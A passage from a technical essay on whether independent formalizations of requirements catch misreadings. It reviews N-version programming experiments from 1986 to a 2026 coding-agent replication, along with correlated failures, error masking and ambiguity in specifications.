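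### From program inputs to requirement sentences

Both models concern programs that receive a stream of inputs. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that the same mathematics describes common mistakes by different people at one task, which is closer to formalization, but they add that many such applications had not yet been studied empirically. Applying the models to requirements means treating a sentence as the input and a formalizer as the program, which requires several assumptions.

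The model requires each sentence to have an intended meaning, so that every formalization either misreads it or does not. If the engineer has never decided when the relief valve may close again, no formalization of that point is right or wrong, and the model's definition of difficulty does not apply to the sentence.

The sentences also need weights. Inputs can be weighted by how often they arise in use, but a formalizer translates each sentence only once. The example weights all sentences equally. A team more worried about consequences could weight each sentence by the harm a misreading would do, and a few hard sentences about safety might then account for most of the risk.

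Difficulty is relative to a population of formalizers. A sentence about relief valves may be hard for programmers but easy for process engineers. If both formalizations come from the same language model, the population is the range of that model's outputs. A sentence that the model misreads nearly every time then has a difficulty near 1, even if a person would easily understand it.

The most fragile assumption is that, for a given sentence, an error by one formalizer does not make an error by the other more likely. Working separately does not guarantee this. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) describes a project in which one team discovers an ambiguity and the managers send every team the same clarification. This makes the versions less diverse, and if the clarification is wrong, it can make them all fail on the inputs it affects.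 A list of variables with a misleading description can similarly lead formalizers to make the same error.

One way to keep the model is to treat the clarification or variable list as part of the sentence. The sentence's difficulty is then the proportion of formalizers who misread it when given that material. A sentence that would have misled 30% of formalizers without the material may now mislead nearly all of them. The formula still holds with the new difficulties.

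### Misreading the same sentence in different ways

The 2.5% in the example is the probability that both formalizers misread a sentence. It is an upper limit on the probability that they share a misreading, because two different misreadings still raise an alarm. If the wrong readings of a sentence have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, two formalizers share a misreading with probability *p*₁² + *p*₂² + …, which equals θ² only when there is a single wrong reading.

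If half of all formalizers misread a hard sentence, two working independently will both misread it 25% of the time. If there is only one wrong reading, comparing their formalizations will detect none of these shared errors. With two equally tempting wrong readings, they will share a misreading 12.5% of the time, and with five, 5% of the time. Comparison therefore misses fewer misreadings when a sentence can be misread in many ways than when it has only one tempting wrong reading. When a sentence omits something and nobody notices, the only wrong reading is the literal one.

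The average error rate can also mislead. With one wrong reading per sentence, 2.7% of all agreed formalizations in the example are wrong. But on a hard sentence, both formalizers are right 25% of the time and wrong in the same way 25% of the time, so half of their agreements there are wrong. On an easy sentence, about one agreement in 10,000 is wrong. If other formalizers have already disagreed about a sentence, a later agreement on it deserves much less trust than the document's average suggests, but there will be no such disagreement about a sentence that everyone misreads in the same way.

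### What a long run of agreement establishes

Researchers have studied this question for programs. In *comparison testing*, also called back-to-back testing, a team runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and investigates every disagreement. The team can run millions of tests because nobody has to work out the correct outputs beforehand. *The Predictive Information Obtained by Testing Multiple Software Versions* (Lee and Eckhardt, 1987) states that this method assumes identical wrong outputs are very rare compared with other errors.

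*Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) includes an analysis, done with Susan Brilliant, of what happens when errors are correlated. Suppose a fault in one version causes a failure on a proportion *p* of inputs. The *overlap ratio* *r* is the share of those failures in which a fault in the other version produces the same wrong output, so the two versions agree. A tester who knew all the correct outputs would need 1/*p* tests on average to find the fault.

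Comparison can reveal the fault directly, through a visible failure, which happens on a proportion (1 − *r*)*p* of inputs. It can also reveal the other version's fault first, and once the team has repaired that one, every failure of the remaining fault is visible. If both faults are the same size, the first disagreement takes 1/(2(1 − *r*)*p*) tests on average. Half the time it exposes the other fault, and finding the remaining one then takes another 1/*p* tests on average. The average total is (2 − *r*)/(2 − 2*r*) times what the all-knowing tester would need. In the worst case, the other fault never shows by itself, and the factor is 1/(1 − *r*).

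The last column below gives the number of tests needed, in that worst case, for a 95% chance of finding a fault that causes a failure on one input in a million.

| Overlap ratio | Delay factor, equal faults | Delay factor, worst case | Tests for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 million |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 6 million |
| 0.9 | 5.5 | 10 | 30 million |
| 0.98 | 25.5 | 50 | 150 million |
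| 1 | infinite | infinite | no number is enough |

If the versions' failures overlap only partly, comparing outputs takes longer to reveal the fault, though automated testing can often run long enough, but if they overlap completely, comparison never reveals it. After 3 million random tests without a disagreement, a team can be 95% confident that the versions disagree on fewer than about one input in a million. The tests don't measure how often the versions are wrong together, because identical failures also produce no disagreement.

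An equivalence check on two formulas covers every behaviour at once, so if the solver finishes, the only errors it misses are those that overlap completely, with an overlap ratio of 1. Knight makes a related criticism of an analysis by Saglietti and Ehrenberger, who assumed that two versions are less likely to fail identically than to disagree. That may be true when testing begins, but each repair removes disagreements and leaves identical failures in place. After exhaustive comparison, the probability of disagreement is zero, but the versions may still fail identically.

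Popov and Littlewood put bounds on what the repairs achieve. If versions that fail together never give the same wrong output, comparison is as good as testing against a perfect judge. If they always give the same wrong output, each version improves individually, but the pair fails together exactly as often as before.

To find out which of these situations it is in, a team has to compare a sample of agreed formalizations with the intended meaning, because more agreement cannot settle the question. If 5.7% of the agreed formalizations are wrong, as in the calculation with a misleading text, the team must check about 50 for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If the formalizers err independently and only 0.6% are wrong, it must check about 490.

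## The launch interceptor experiments of 1986 and 2026

In the best-known experiment on how often people working separately make the same error, Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write a program from the same requirements document in 1986. In 2026 another group gave that document to AI coding agents. Knight and Leveson had already removed the ambiguities they knew of, so the two experiments mostly show which errors writers share when the text is clear.

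The program belongs to a simple anti-missile system. It reads up to 100 radar echoes, given as points in a plane, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The decision depends on 15 conditions. One condition is that at least one set of three consecutive points cannot fit inside a circle of a given radius. The program must report its intermediate results as well as the decision, for a total of 241 true-or-false outputs. The Research Triangle Institute had found unexpected ambiguities when it used the problem in an earlier experiment, so Knight and Leveson rewrote the document before giving it to the students.

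Nine of the students were at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the project with each other and answered questions only by email. If a question exposed a general flaw in the document, everyone received the answer. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

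The 27 programs then ran on a million random cases. A program failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program. By this measure the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of cases. On average, a program failed about 700 cases.

### Ten times more coincidences than independence predicts

To test for independence, Knight and Leveson took each program's observed failure rate as its probability of failing on any case. If the programs fail independently, then

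```
nobody fails:        P0    = (1 − p1)(1 − p2) … (1 − p27)
exactly one fails:   P1    = P0 × [p1/(1 − p1) + … + p27/(1 − p27)]
two or more fail:    Pmore = 1 − P0 − P1
```

At the observed failure rates, two or more programs would fail together on about 127 cases in a million if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a blog post that compares the two experiments. Two or more programs actually failed together on 1,255 cases. Under independence, the count would have a standard deviation of about 11. Knight and Leveson calculated that the observed count was 100.51 standard deviations too high (z = 100.51), when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

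Failures shared by more programs are even harder to explain by chance. If the programs failed independently at the same rates, we would expect three or more to fail together on less than one of the million cases. This happened on 704 cases, including two on which eight programs failed.

Similar teaching does not explain the common faults, because all of those in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two gave the same wrong outputs, comparing them would have revealed none of the Virginia program's failures.

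### Mistakes about geometry and arithmetic

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. They describe two of these shared faults.

Four programmers compared angles by comparing their cosines, which works in exact arithmetic. But the document required programmers to compare real numbers to only six significant digits, and cosines change very slowly near 180 degrees. To six digits, the cosines of 179.95 and 180 degrees are both −1.00000, while the angles in radians are 3.14072 and 3.14159. The four programs therefore treated some different angles as equal. Knight and Leveson attributed this to a poor understanding of numerical analysis.

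The other shared fault concerns whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, since the points are in line if that angle is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of these two angles. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times because of this omission and another failed 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases.

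Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults, including these two, came from an ambiguity, inconsistency or deficiency in the document. The experiment is therefore not evidence that ambiguous text leads readers into the same error, because these programmers knew what the text asked for and got the mathematics wrong. Bishop treats Knight and Leveson's judgement only as a claim, which rests on independent review and on the lessons of the earlier experiment.

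Formalizers can make this kind of mistake too. Someone who formalizes "the three points lie on a straight line" may write that the angle is 180 degrees and forget that it can also be 0. The formula is then a misreading, even though its writer read every word correctly. If another formalizer forgets the same case, the equivalence check passes. Rewording the requirement would probably not help, but a reviewer who knows some geometry might notice the missing case.

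Ordinary slips were less of a problem. One programmer wrote `y[i]` instead of `y[j]`, and the program failed 1,297 times. Another wrote a function that returned no result on one path, which caused 607 failures. Comparing versions works well for catching such slips, because other writers rarely slip in exactly the same place.

### Different mistakes that fail together

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures to faults in the programs. Some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which suggests that parts of the problem were harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. Others had made errors that looked quite different, yet their programs failed on the same inputs. Brilliant and colleagues conclude that some inputs are special cases that cause trouble in several parts of a solution.

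The four programs that compared cosines each failed between 71 and 206 times as a result, but this fault made two or more of them fail on the same case only eight times. So the number of people who make the same mistake is a poor guide to how often their programs fail together.

Some of the special cases are tiny. Paul Ammann and Knight mapped the inputs on which two of the faults caused failures, varying two coordinates between −40 and 40 and keeping everything else fixed. A grid with steps of 0.2 was fine enough to outline the failing region for one fault, while for the other they used steps of 0.000001. Inside each region, the program failed at every grid point.

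Random tests rarely hit a region that small, which helps explain how faults survived the 200 acceptance tests. An equivalence check on two formulas covers every case, including rare ones like these, but it cannot reveal a case that both formulas get wrong, even if their writers made different mistakes.

### The dispute with the UCLA group

The group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), that developed N-version programming did not consider the experiment a fair test. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote Avizienis and three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, and answer them point by point. The critics objected that the student programmers had followed no disciplined process, tested too little and worked on too small a problem. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of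 the faults before acceptance.

The critics also had their own results, from an experiment in which six UCLA teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages. Among the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson answer that programs can fail together without having identical faults, and that the published UCLA papers report no test of whether the failures were independent. A NASA experiment with 20 programs did test for independence and also rejected it. Its development method was close to UCLA's, and Kelly was among the investigators.

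Professional experience did not clearly prevent correlated failures either. One Irvine participant had worked as a professional scientific programmer for more than ten years, yet their program's failures correlated with those of a program written by a Virginia student with no such experience.

Knight and Leveson also criticize the 64-page UCLA document, which specified algorithms, variables and data structures. The UCLA investigators themselves reported that programmers generally implemented the algorithms in its figures from top to bottom. Programs that copy one design will seldom disagree, so their agreement is little evidence that the design is right. A similar problem arises when formalizers receive a detailed list of variables.

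Joseph made the narrower objection that a vote returns a wrong result only if the failing programs give the same wrong output, whereas Knight and Leveson counted a three-version system as failing whenever two of its programs failed. They reply that a system without a majority has also failed, since it delivers no result. That is fair for an aircraft, but Joseph's distinction is more useful for a team comparing formalizations, because the team would notice two different wrong answers. The distinction made no difference in this program, since Knight and Leveson got identical results when they repeated the vote separately for each output.

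The UCLA process seems to have reduced the number of shared faults. Bishop counts eight similar faults in the launch interceptor programs, with up to four programs sharing one. In a later flight-control experiment that used a revised version of the process, 12 programs had only two similar faults, and no more than two programs shared either. The problems and the amount of testing also differed, so the process may not explain the whole reduction.

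### Error masking

Part of the excess in 1986 may have come from the structure of the problem rather than from shared mistakes. Most of the launch conditions hold if at least one set of points satisfies them. If a program misjudges one set, its answer for the whole condition changes only when no other set satisfies the condition. Otherwise the mistake stays hidden, which Bishop calls *error masking*. The radar data determine whether another set satisfies the condition, so mistakes in different programs tend to become visible on the same inputs.

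A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose two programs make internal mistakes independently, with probabilities *a* and *b*, and mistakes are visible on a proportion *m* of inputs.

```
each program fails:       a × m   and   b × m
both fail:                a × b × m
independence predicts:    (a × m) × (b × m)  =  a × b × m²
```

The programs fail together 1/*m* times as often as they would if their failures were independent. If mistakes are visible on one input in ten, the programs fail together ten times as often, even though the programmers' mistakes were unrelated.

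Bishop puts the possible effect of masking in the launch interceptor program at one or two orders of magnitude and suggests that the program could be "something of a 'worst case'". The excess in 1986 was about tenfold, so masking could account for much of it. Masking cannot explain all of it, because Brilliant and colleagues found equivalent errors in different programs. Bishop also reports that dependent failures limited the gains in later experiments where little masking was possible.

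Masking matters much less when comparing formulas. It reduces the number of behaviours that reveal an error, but a solver can show a difference with only one of them, and an error masked on every possible behaviour does no harm.

### The same document given to coding agents

A coding agent is a language model in a program that lets it write, run and correct code. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave agents the 1986 document word for word. They used 23 models in five agent systems, such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, and asked for a program in each of Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of the rest, 12 produced no usable program, five crashed and four gave wrong outputs.

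| | 1986, students | 2026, coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs run on a million cases | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | about 700 | 387 |
| Coincident failures expected under independence | 127 | 115 |
| Coincident failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |

The failure rates are not strictly comparable, because Ron and colleagues wrote their own reference program and generated their own random cases. They also ran each combination of system, model and language only once. Still, the test again clearly rejects independence, with z = 29.20.

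Nearly all of the 429 coincident failures come from one cluster of programs. The published counts fit together exactly if 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 cases and two others fail together on another 10. Of the 17,296 possible sets of three programs, 5,452 would then have a majority that fails on at least one case. The other 11,844 would have no majority failures, which matches the number Ron and colleagues report.

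The cluster largely persisted across agent systems and languages. Where both programs in a pair failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same cases in 87 of 158 pairs from different agent systems and 34 of 52 pairs from the same system. Codex was the exception, as none of its 11 admitted programs failed. Ron and colleagues list shared training data and overlapping model lineages among the possible reasons for similarities between agents.

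They argue that redundancy is worthwhile anyway. A majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of the 387 average comes from one program, which failed 10,469 times, more than all the others combined, and usually when no other program failed. A vote easily removes such failures, but it does not remove the 419 cases if two or more of the three programs belong to the cluster, as they do in 31% of triples.

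Comparison does better on the same programs. If the 18 programs give matching wrong outputs, comparing three programs misses the error only when all three are among the 18, which happens in 4.7% of triples. But when two randomly chosen programs agree on those 419 cases, there is about a one in four chance that both are wrong.

### Circles and angles

The failures were concentrated in conditions 9 and 14, which test whether three points, picked from the list at fixed spacings, fit inside a circle of a given radius. The answer depends on the smallest circle that contains all three. Many agents instead computed the *circumcircle*, which passes through all three points and can be much larger if the triangle is flat. For example, the points (−2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1) have a circumcircle of radius 2.5, but a circle of radius 2 around the origin contains them. If the given radius is 2.2, the points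 fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle reports that they don't.

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but that seems wrong for this one. The requirement is to determine whether a circle can contain the points, which is easy to understand but hard to compute. The agents made a mistake in geometry, like the forgotten angle in 1986.

The diagnosis does not fully explain why the Rust programs failed only on conditions 9 and 14. Condition 2 applies the same test to three consecutive points, so a program with this mistake should fail there too. Masking may partly explain the difference, because a list of 100 points contains 98 consecutive triples, any of which can hide a mistake about another, but may contain only one triple with wide spacings.

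A formalizer could avoid the circumcircle error more easily than a programmer, because a formula can state that some centre is within the given radius of all three points without computing the smallest circle. That statement is close to the English wording of the requirement. Experiments with programs may therefore overstate how often formalizers would share errors of this type. The advantage would disappear if the formalizers had to use a fixed list of variables that offered only `circumradius`.

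Conditions 3 and 10, which concern angles, do involve a flaw in the text. An angle can be measured clockwise or counterclockwise, and the document's glossary states that either will do. That is true in exact arithmetic but not when programs compare numbers to six significant digits. Suppose three points form an angle of 0.100001 radians, and the condition requires an angle below 0.100004. These numbers still differ at six digits, so the condition is met. Measured in the other direction, the angle is 6.183184 and must be above 6.183181. Both numbers round to 6.18318, so the condition fails.

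The failing programs all came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. They measured the angle in a way the document allows, and counted as wrong only because the reference program measured it the other way. They are probably the two programs that failed together on 10 cases. If so, this ambiguity in the document accounts for 10 of the 429 coincident failures, and the mistake about circles accounts for most or all of the rest.

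Knight and Leveson's judgement about the text still holds, because it concerned only the shared faults they had found in 1986. But the flaw would be easy to miss in a comparison of formalizations. If one formalizer measures the angle clockwise and another counterclockwise, and both write their formulas over exact real numbers, the formulas are equivalent and the check passes. A solver could return the two angles above as a distinguishing case only if the formulas also described the six-digit comparison.

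## Shared errors traced to ambiguous or incomplete requirements documents

Knight and Leveson corrected the launch interceptor document before anyone programmed from it, so most of the shared faults in that experiment were mistakes about geometry and arithmetic. In other experiments, the teams' documents still had gaps and ambiguities, which caused some of the shared faults.

One of the earliest took place at KFK, the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe. Three teams worked from one specification, each in a different programming language, and wrote software for a reactor trip system, which shuts down a nuclear reactor when conditions become unsafe. Bishop reports 104 faults in total, of which 12 came from the specification. After acceptance testing 18 faults remained, and 10 of those came from the specification. If the 18 are among the 104, the tests removed most of the ordinary faults and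 hardly any of the specification faults:

| | Faults found overall | Left after acceptance testing | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the specification | 12 | 10 | 83% |
| Other | 92 | 8 | 9% |

In 10 cases, two of the three programs had the same fault. Bishop blames incomplete and ambiguous requirements, which led programmers to make wrong and potentially identical choices, but does not say how many of the 10 shared faults came from the requirements.

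### Seven faults in three reactor programs

The Project on Diverse Software (PODS) is the closest thing to a historical measurement of how often a faulty requirements document makes its readers disagree and how often it leads them to the same mistake. *PODS* (Bishop, Esp and colleagues, 1986) describes the project as a collaboration to find out how different development techniques affect reliability. Teams of experienced programmers in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program for a simple reactor protection system, with good quality control. When the project ran the three programs against each other, every fault it found came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements specification. Five of the faults each appeared in only one program, and two each appeared in two programs.

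Three programs form three pairs, so seven faults give 21 comparisons between two programs.

| | Faults | Pairs that disagree | Pairs wrong in the same way | Pairs both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in one program | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Fault in two programs | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 14 | 2 | 5 |

At least one program was wrong in 16 of these comparisons. The programs disagreed in 14 of them (a split reading) and shared the misreading in the other two. Comparing two programs would therefore have missed about one misreading in eight, while comparing all three would have missed none.

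That is encouraging, but seven faults are very few. Two of the seven were shared, so if we treat the faults as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true proportion is 4% to 71%. The sample was not really random, since all seven faults came from one set of requirements and one set of teams. The project also used two specification methods, which may have made the teams' readings more varied than one text would have.

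The count also has a bias, because comparing the programs could not have put a misreading that all three teams shared on the list.

A follow-up project found a fault that the original comparison had missed. It took early, still-faulty versions of the PODS programs and debugged them again using only comparison, which found 31 of 33 known faults. It then compared the repaired programs with the original project's final programs, by then labeled "perfect". This revealed the other two faults and a new one shared by the "perfect" programs. According to Bishop, an incorrect acceptance test had caused the new fault. Any program that passed the test had to contain the error, so the test itself was a common cause.

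One of the last two known faults may not have been a fault, since the program followed what Bishop calls a quite reasonable interpretation of the specification. With so few faults, one doubtful case noticeably changes the proportions.

The follow-up also measured how strongly the faults' failures were related. For two faults *a* and *b*, it divided the observed rate of coincident failure by the rate that independence predicts:

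```
D = P(a and b both fail) / (P(a fails) × P(b fails))
```

Independent faults have D = 1. If both programs contain the same fault, and it causes failures on a proportion *p* of inputs, they always fail together, so D = *p* / *p*² = 1/*p*. A shared misreading that causes failures on one input in a thousand gives D = 1,000. Assuming independence underestimates joint failures by the largest factor for the rarest shared errors, which are also the hardest to find by testing. In the PODS programs, most of the fault pairs with D above 1 were connected with the known shared faults from the specification.

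### One document and twenty teams

The NASA experiment that also rejected independence was larger, with 20 programs. *Development of N-Version Software Samples for an Experiment in Software Fault Tolerance* (Lauterbach, 1987) describes how forty graduate students at four universities, working in pairs for about ten weeks, wrote them from one English specification. The program, part of an aircraft's navigation system, reads eight accelerometers, identifies those that have failed, and estimates the aircraft's acceleration from the rest.

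The students submitted 242 questions about the specification. By Lauterbach's count, 36% concerned ambiguities and 12% pointed out errors. Every team received every answer, so the misreadings in the finished programs remained despite a good deal of clarification.

Each program first had to pass 75 acceptance tests. The investigators then added the clarifications to the specification and handed the programs to 20 new programmers for a certification phase with about 1,200 tests. Finally, they ran more than 900,000 simulated flight cases. An early report on the results, *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* (1989), lists 61 distinct faults. Seven of these, fewer than 12%, were positively correlated, meaning they made programs fail together more often than chance would predict. Proper testing would easily have caught most of the seven. Only two were difficult, and both came from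 ambiguities in the specification.

*Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance* (Vouk and McAllister, 1990) lists the individual misreadings. One concerns sensors that had failed before the program started. Each sensor needs an offset, a correction that the program calculates from readings taken on the ground. The specification lists the offset as an output for all eight sensors, but elsewhere says that failed sensors "are not to be considered in subsequent processing". Fifteen of the 20 programs did not calculate the offset and some other values for failed sensors, which the investigators counted as wrong. Vouk and McAllister attribute this to unclear and possibly ambiguous text, and to the students' lack of knowledge of the application. The sentence about failed sensors seems a likely cause, because a programmer who took it literally would skip the calculation.

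Another misreading concerns how the program finds a faulty sensor. The sensors sit in pairs on the four sloping faces of a pyramid, A to D. For any two faces, the program can calculate the acceleration along the line where their planes meet, once from each face, and check that the results match. This gives six comparisons. A faulty sensor on face B should put the three comparisons that involve B out of tolerance. The specification requires the program to eliminate "the face common to all out of tolerance comparisons".

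Suppose only the A–B and B–C comparisons fail. Both involve face B, so a program that looks for a bad sensor on B complies with the text. Seven programs did this when two or three comparisons failed, and another two did it even when only one failed. Vouk and McAllister attribute both misreadings to ambiguity. The specification was apparently meant to require at least three failed comparisons before a program looked for a bad sensor on a face, but it only works through an example with three and does not exclude fewer.

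The next table gives the probability that programs picked at random from the 20 would all share a misreading.

| Misreading | Programs with it | Two share it | Three share it | Five share it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No offset for failed sensors | 15 | 55% | 40% | 19% |
| Blame a face after two or three failed comparisons | 7 | 11% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Blame a face after one, two or three | 2 | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |

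Comparing the programs would usually have exposed the misreadings about failed comparisons, because the text left readers several options. It would have exposed the misreading of the offset much less often, because 15 of the 20 programs shared it, enough to win a majority vote. Both kinds of misreading came from ambiguity in the same document, so a team that knows a sentence is ambiguous still can't tell whether its formalizers will disagree about it.

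### Why the published spans differ

The *span* of a fault is the number of programs that contain it. Published accounts of the NASA experiment give very different maximum spans, mainly because they count faults at different stages and group them differently.

| Span | What it counts | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Programs with any fault in detecting failed sensors (14 different faults) | After acceptance testing |
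| 15 | Programs that omit the offset and related values | After acceptance testing |
| 14 | Largest span in the 1989 report | System testing |
| 10 | Programs that round a displayed value wrongly | After acceptance testing |
| 5 | Programs that mishandle four failed comparisons | After certification |

Bishop's review gives 5 as the largest number of NASA programs that shared a fault, which matches the count after certification. One misreading had earlier affected three quarters of the programs, so someone who reads only the review's figure, which is a quarter of them, could underestimate how widely misreadings were shared. The earlier figures are more relevant to independent formalization, because a team compares formalizations when they are new, before anyone has tested them extensively.

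The total number of faults differs for a similar reason. Vouk and McAllister include faults from the flight simulations, so they count about 80 faults instead of 61. They call just under 20% of those 80 shared.

A large span does not mean that all the programs give the same wrong answer. In the certification tests, at most eight programs gave the same wrong yes-or-no answer about whether the whole system was working, and Vouk and McAllister could not trace this to any single shared fault.

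### Why specification faults survive testing

Testers work out the expected result of each test from the requirements. If a tester reads an ambiguous sentence the same way as the programmer, the program passes. If the document leaves out a case, the tester may not think to test it. Neither problem hides a slip such as a wrong array index. This would explain why acceptance testing at KFK removed about nine tenths of the other faults but only two of the 12 specification faults.

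A carefully written reference program has the same weakness. The NASA investigators judged the certification tests with a "golden" program that they had tested and inspected extensively. During certification they found a fault in it and had to add five tests for functions that it had missed. Until then, a program that missed the same functions would have passed the tests.

Certification removed the specification faults that the NASA investigators had identified, but the investigators had amended the document by then. In UCLA's six-language flight-control experiment, only two of 93 faults were both shared and due to the specification. Bishop attributes those two to illegible text and to a failure to act on a change in the specification.

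Testing can also miss a misreading because it rarely affects the output. Voas and Kassab, in *Simulating Specification Errors and Ambiguities in Systems Employing Design Diversity* (1997), propose a way to measure this by planting errors in finished programs. To simulate an error in the specification (a shared misreading, in the terms used here), their tool changes an intermediate result by the same amount in every program. If the planted error lowers a calculated altitude by 30, a program that calculated 500 continues with 470 and one that calculated 40 continues with 10. To simulate an ambiguity (a split reading), the tool makes the change in a randomly chosen group of programs and leaves at least one unchanged.

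They tried only the first procedure, on five student programs for the traffic lights at one junction, which they call a toy example. They planted errors in 11 calculations, one at a time, on 510 inputs, giving 5,610 cases. They continued with the 69% of cases in which a majority of the programs agreed before they planted an error. The planted error changed the majority's decision in 23% of these. In the other 77%, a tester who looked only at the result of the vote would have seen nothing wrong, even with a perfect list of expected results.

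Errors in the calculation for the eastbound red light changed the vote most often, 164 times. Voas and Kassab think this calculation was sensitive because cars arriving at the same moment had confused several teams, though the tests also exercised it more often than the others. A team could use such results to decide which sentences in the requirements to check most carefully with the person who wrote them.

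The procedure for ambiguities would be less informative about how people read, because it randomly picks the number of programs that adopt the second reading. In the NASA results, this number can be 2 or 15 out of 20, depending on the sentence. The procedure could show how much damage a given split between the two readings would do, but finding the actual split requires experiments with readers.

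### Omissions and ambiguities compared

None of these experiments gives separate counts for omissions and ambiguities. The KFK and PODS results combine them. The NASA investigators define specification faults to include omissions, but most of the shared faults they trace clearly to the specification are ambiguities.

The NASA specification, however, had at least one important gap. It gave no rule for failed comparisons that have no face in common. Three of the six comparisons can fail in 20 combinations, only four of which share a face, and four or more failed comparisons never share one. Walker and Caglayan (1991), in *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, found five programs, from three universities, that mishandled four failed comparisons. Three of the five also mishandled three failed comparisons with no common face. The programmers had generally assumed that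 these situations would never occur.

Vouk and McAllister class these as design faults and blame the programmers' lack of knowledge. One could just as well blame the document for omitting the case, which would mean that certification did not remove every specification fault. This kind of judgement probably makes omissions look rarer than they are, because investigators can point to an ambiguous sentence but can easily blame a missing one on the programmer's lack of knowledge.

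One team at North Carolina State University noticed the gap and asked what to do. The coordinators replied that if such a case was possible, the program would have to declare the whole system failed. One of the UCLA programs did that when three comparisons failed without a common face, and Walker and Caglayan count it as incorrect. A later amendment may have reversed the coordinators' answer. If none did, the program was wrong only because the people in charge had not decided what they wanted, and comparing programs could not have resolved that.

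The five programs varied in how they responded to the gap. When four comparisons failed, two programs declared the whole system failed, while the other three, at least in some cases, found no faulty face. Comparing a program from the first group with one from the second would have exposed the problem. The programs differed because a program has to output something even in situations its programmer never considered, and that output depends on how the rest of the code happens to work.

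A formula can leave a case unspecified, as the relief valve formulas do for an opening at 2 bar. Two formalizers who overlook the same case will often write equivalent formulas where two programmers would have written programs that behave differently. Experiments with programs therefore probably understate how often omissions cause shared misreadings among formalizers. The experiments should be a better guide to ambiguities, because a formalizer has to choose between the readings of a sentence, as a programmer does.

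## Why readers of one sentence agree or differ on its meaning

One ambiguous passage in the NASA specification misled 15 of the 20 teams and another misled only two, so ambiguity alone doesn't explain why readers agree or differ. It also matters which meaning comes to mind first and whether it is the same for every reader.

### Settling on a meaning without noticing

A reader of an ambiguous sentence often takes the first meaning that comes to mind and never notices another. Berry, Kamsties and Krieger (2003), in *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification*, call this *unconscious disambiguation*. Don Gause, a requirements researcher they cite, lists it among the five most important causes of failed requirements. *Ambiguity Identification and Measurement of NL Texts for RE* points out that the writer may be just as unaware of the other meanings. Berry (2007), in *Ambiguity in NL Requirements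 Documents*, notes that moving straight to a formal language doesn't help if the formalizer has already misunderstood the idea.

One example is a rule that pumps must shut off if the water in a tank "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". The level could be the mean, median, root mean square or minimum over the past 4 seconds. The software engineers assumed the minimum and did not notice the other readings. Suppose waves make the level swing between 99 and 105 meters every second. The mean is about 102 meters, so the tank is too full, but under the engineers' reading the pumps keep running because the level dips below 100 in every wave.

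Berry and colleagues admit that they also saw only the minimum reading, because the text did not mention waves. If they and the software engineers had each written a formula, their formulas would have passed an equivalence check. They add that engineers in many other fields would normally assume the root mean square. A formalizer from one of those fields would probably have exposed the problem.

Shared habits of language have a similar effect. Take the sentence "The monitor shall only alert the nurse." Under the strict rule for placing "only", this means the monitor does nothing except alert the nurse. In everyday use, it means the monitor alerts nobody except the nurse. Berry and colleagues observe that two people who follow the strict rule understand each other, as do two people who ignore it. Two strict formalizers would therefore agree, and both would misread a writer who used the word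 loosely.

Many ambiguities are visible only to someone who knows the system or its surroundings. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001), in *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections*, report one document with 54 such ambiguities and only four that depended on language alone. They also cite experiments in which readers of an ambiguous sentence often had one preferred reading once they considered the context. Context can therefore lead readers to agree on the right meaning, but if it omits a relevant fact, they may all choose the wrong one.

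### The ambiguity poll

In *Exploring Requirements* (1989), Donald Gause and Gerald Weinberg proposed the *ambiguity poll* as a way to find differences in interpretation. Several people read the same text and separately answer a question that calls for a number, such as how fast the system must be or what it will cost. A wide range of answers shows that they understood the text differently. The organizer then asks the people who gave the highest and lowest answers how they arrived at them, which helps to find the passage responsible.

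In a similar test, which Berry and colleagues attribute to Davis, ten people each interpret the same sentence. Berry and colleagues object that an eleventh person may find a new interpretation. If 10% of readers would choose a second meaning, ten readers will all miss it about 35% of the time. Asking more people doesn't help if no reader thinks of the second meaning.

A poll can still reveal an error that an equivalence check misses. Suppose we ask the two formalizers of the relief valve sentence how many times the valve may open while the pressure stays below 8 bar. Both would probably answer "none", although their formulas allow any number of openings. They understand the requirement correctly but have written the same wrong formula. Because their answers agree, the error shows up when we compare each answer with that person's own formula.

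### Long sentences and words with several senses

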